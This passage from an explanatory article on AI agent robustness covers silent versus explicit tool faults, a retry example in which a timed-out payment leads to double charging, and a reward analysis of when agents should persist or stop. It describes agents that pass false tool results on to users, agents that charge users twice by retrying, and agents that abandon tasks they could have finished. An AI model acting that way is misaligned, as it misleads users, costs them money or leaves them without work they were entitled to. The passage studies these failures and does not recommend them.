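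The 58.8% figure probably overstates how many wrong values the agents detected, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong. If they raised false alarms equally often in the faulty runs, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values, compared with 88% of the explicit errors.

But recovery didn't depend on visibility in the same way. Runs with a wrong value ended in the expected state almost as often as fault-free runs, and only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate. Across all faults, agents recovered in 55.6% of runs when they noticed the problem and 55.7% when they didn't, but that comparison mixes easy and hard faults. Among faults of the same kind, noticing went with somewhat better recovery, though the link became weak once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models.

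Silent faults may do harm even when a run counts as recovered. The study measures recovery only by the state of the environment, and many wrong values affect only what the agent tells the user. If an agent reads a false fuel level and reports it, this doesn't change the car, so the run counts as recovered. The study shows that agents often miss silent faults, but it can't show how much damage this does.

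Neither using reasoning models nor telling models to check their results helped. The reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, but recovered about equally often. Kraishan also told one pair of models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The pair noticed 59.6% of the wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Newer models may do better, and a single sentence in the prompt on one model family is a limited test.

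Kraishan's experiment exposes a gap in the training studies, though it doesn't measure transfer directly because Kraishan didn't train the models on faults. The runtime errors in AgentRobustBench and the errors that Dong and colleagues inject are all explicit. Learning to respond to error messages doesn't teach an agent when to doubt a normal-looking result. Agent-Reflex did improve on misleading content, though not necessarily because of the injected errors.

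### One habit, three faults

The travel agent described earlier learned to call a tool again after a timeout. If its flight search times out at random 20% of the time, one retry raises the success rate from 80% to 96%, since both calls fail only 4% of the time. Repeating a search takes a few seconds and has no side effects, so retrying is the right habit here.

Next, the search tool returns fares for 14 May when the user asked for 15 May. There is no error message to trigger the agent's habit of retrying. Retrying might not help either, because if the service has stored the wrong result, it will return the same fares again. The agent needs a different habit of comparing the date in the result with the date in the request.

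Then the agent finds the right flight and calls the payment tool, which times out. The message is identical to the one from the search tool, but now it could mean either that the request never arrived or that the payment went through and only the confirmation was lost. If the fare is $400 and the first payment succeeded, a retry brings the user's total charge to $800.

Suppose 5% of payment calls time out, and in 40% of those cases the payment has already gone through. An agent that always retries charges 2% of its users twice. An agent that never retries leaves 3% without a ticket. No fixed response to a timeout avoids both mistakes, just as no classifier in the toy task could resist both attacks. Unlike the classifier, though, the agent can avoid both by looking up the booking before paying again. The payment service can also accept a unique reference with each request, so that it recognises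 a repeat and doesn't charge for it.

The example also shows that faults should be grouped by which response is safe, not by the wording of the error. Most lists would put both timeouts in the same family, so an agent trained on search timeouts would appear to have seen the payment timeout before. An agent that retries after every timeout would get full marks on a test that includes only search timeouts, even though the same habit causes the double payment.

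### Persisting or stopping

For a classifier, the right answer stays the same under every perturbation. A cat in fog is still a cat, so a robust classifier gives the same label with or without the fog. A robust agent sometimes has to change its answer when conditions change. Lv and colleagues distinguish faults that call for a new plan from faults that make the task impossible, and note that a system that only makes predictions never has to make this choice.

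Training an agent to recover from faults can teach it to continue when it should stop. Dong and colleagues kept a perturbed task only if the agent could still complete it, so the injected faults gave it no practice in stopping. OpenAgent's very low transfer share for fatal errors suggests that agents need this practice.

A simple calculation shows how rewards affect the choice. Let p be the chance that the task has become impossible, given what the agent can see, and q the chance that persisting succeeds if the task is still possible. If the agent earns 1 for finishing and nothing otherwise, persisting is worth (1 − p)q on average and stopping is worth 0. Persisting is then never the worse choice, however likely it is that the task is impossible. If the agent also earns 1 for stopping when the task really is impossible, stopping is worth p, and it becomes the better choice when

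$$p > \frac{q}{1+q}$$

If q is 0.8, the agent should stop once the chance that the task is impossible exceeds about 44%. The agent should stop sooner if a failed attempt can also do harm, such as paying twice.

Agents face a problem that classifiers don't. When an error message doesn't show whether a failure is permanent, the agent has to rely on how often such failures were permanent in training. Suppose half of them were, and the best policy in training was to stop every time. If only 5% are permanent in real use, an agent that learned this policy will abandon many tasks it could have finished, even though it saw both the fault and the message in training.

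Clearer messages make the conflict much smaller. The OpenAgent agent trained on all three perturbations refused after nearly every fatal error, and it gained only 2.1 points less on redirection than the agent trained on changed feedback alone. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, classifiers trained on several perturbation families usually lost 5 to 10 points. But OpenAgent's redirection notices name another tool to use, so the agent can tell from the text that the task is still possible. A real service may return the same generic error for a brief overload and a permanent shutdown, so the agent has to find out which it is or guess.
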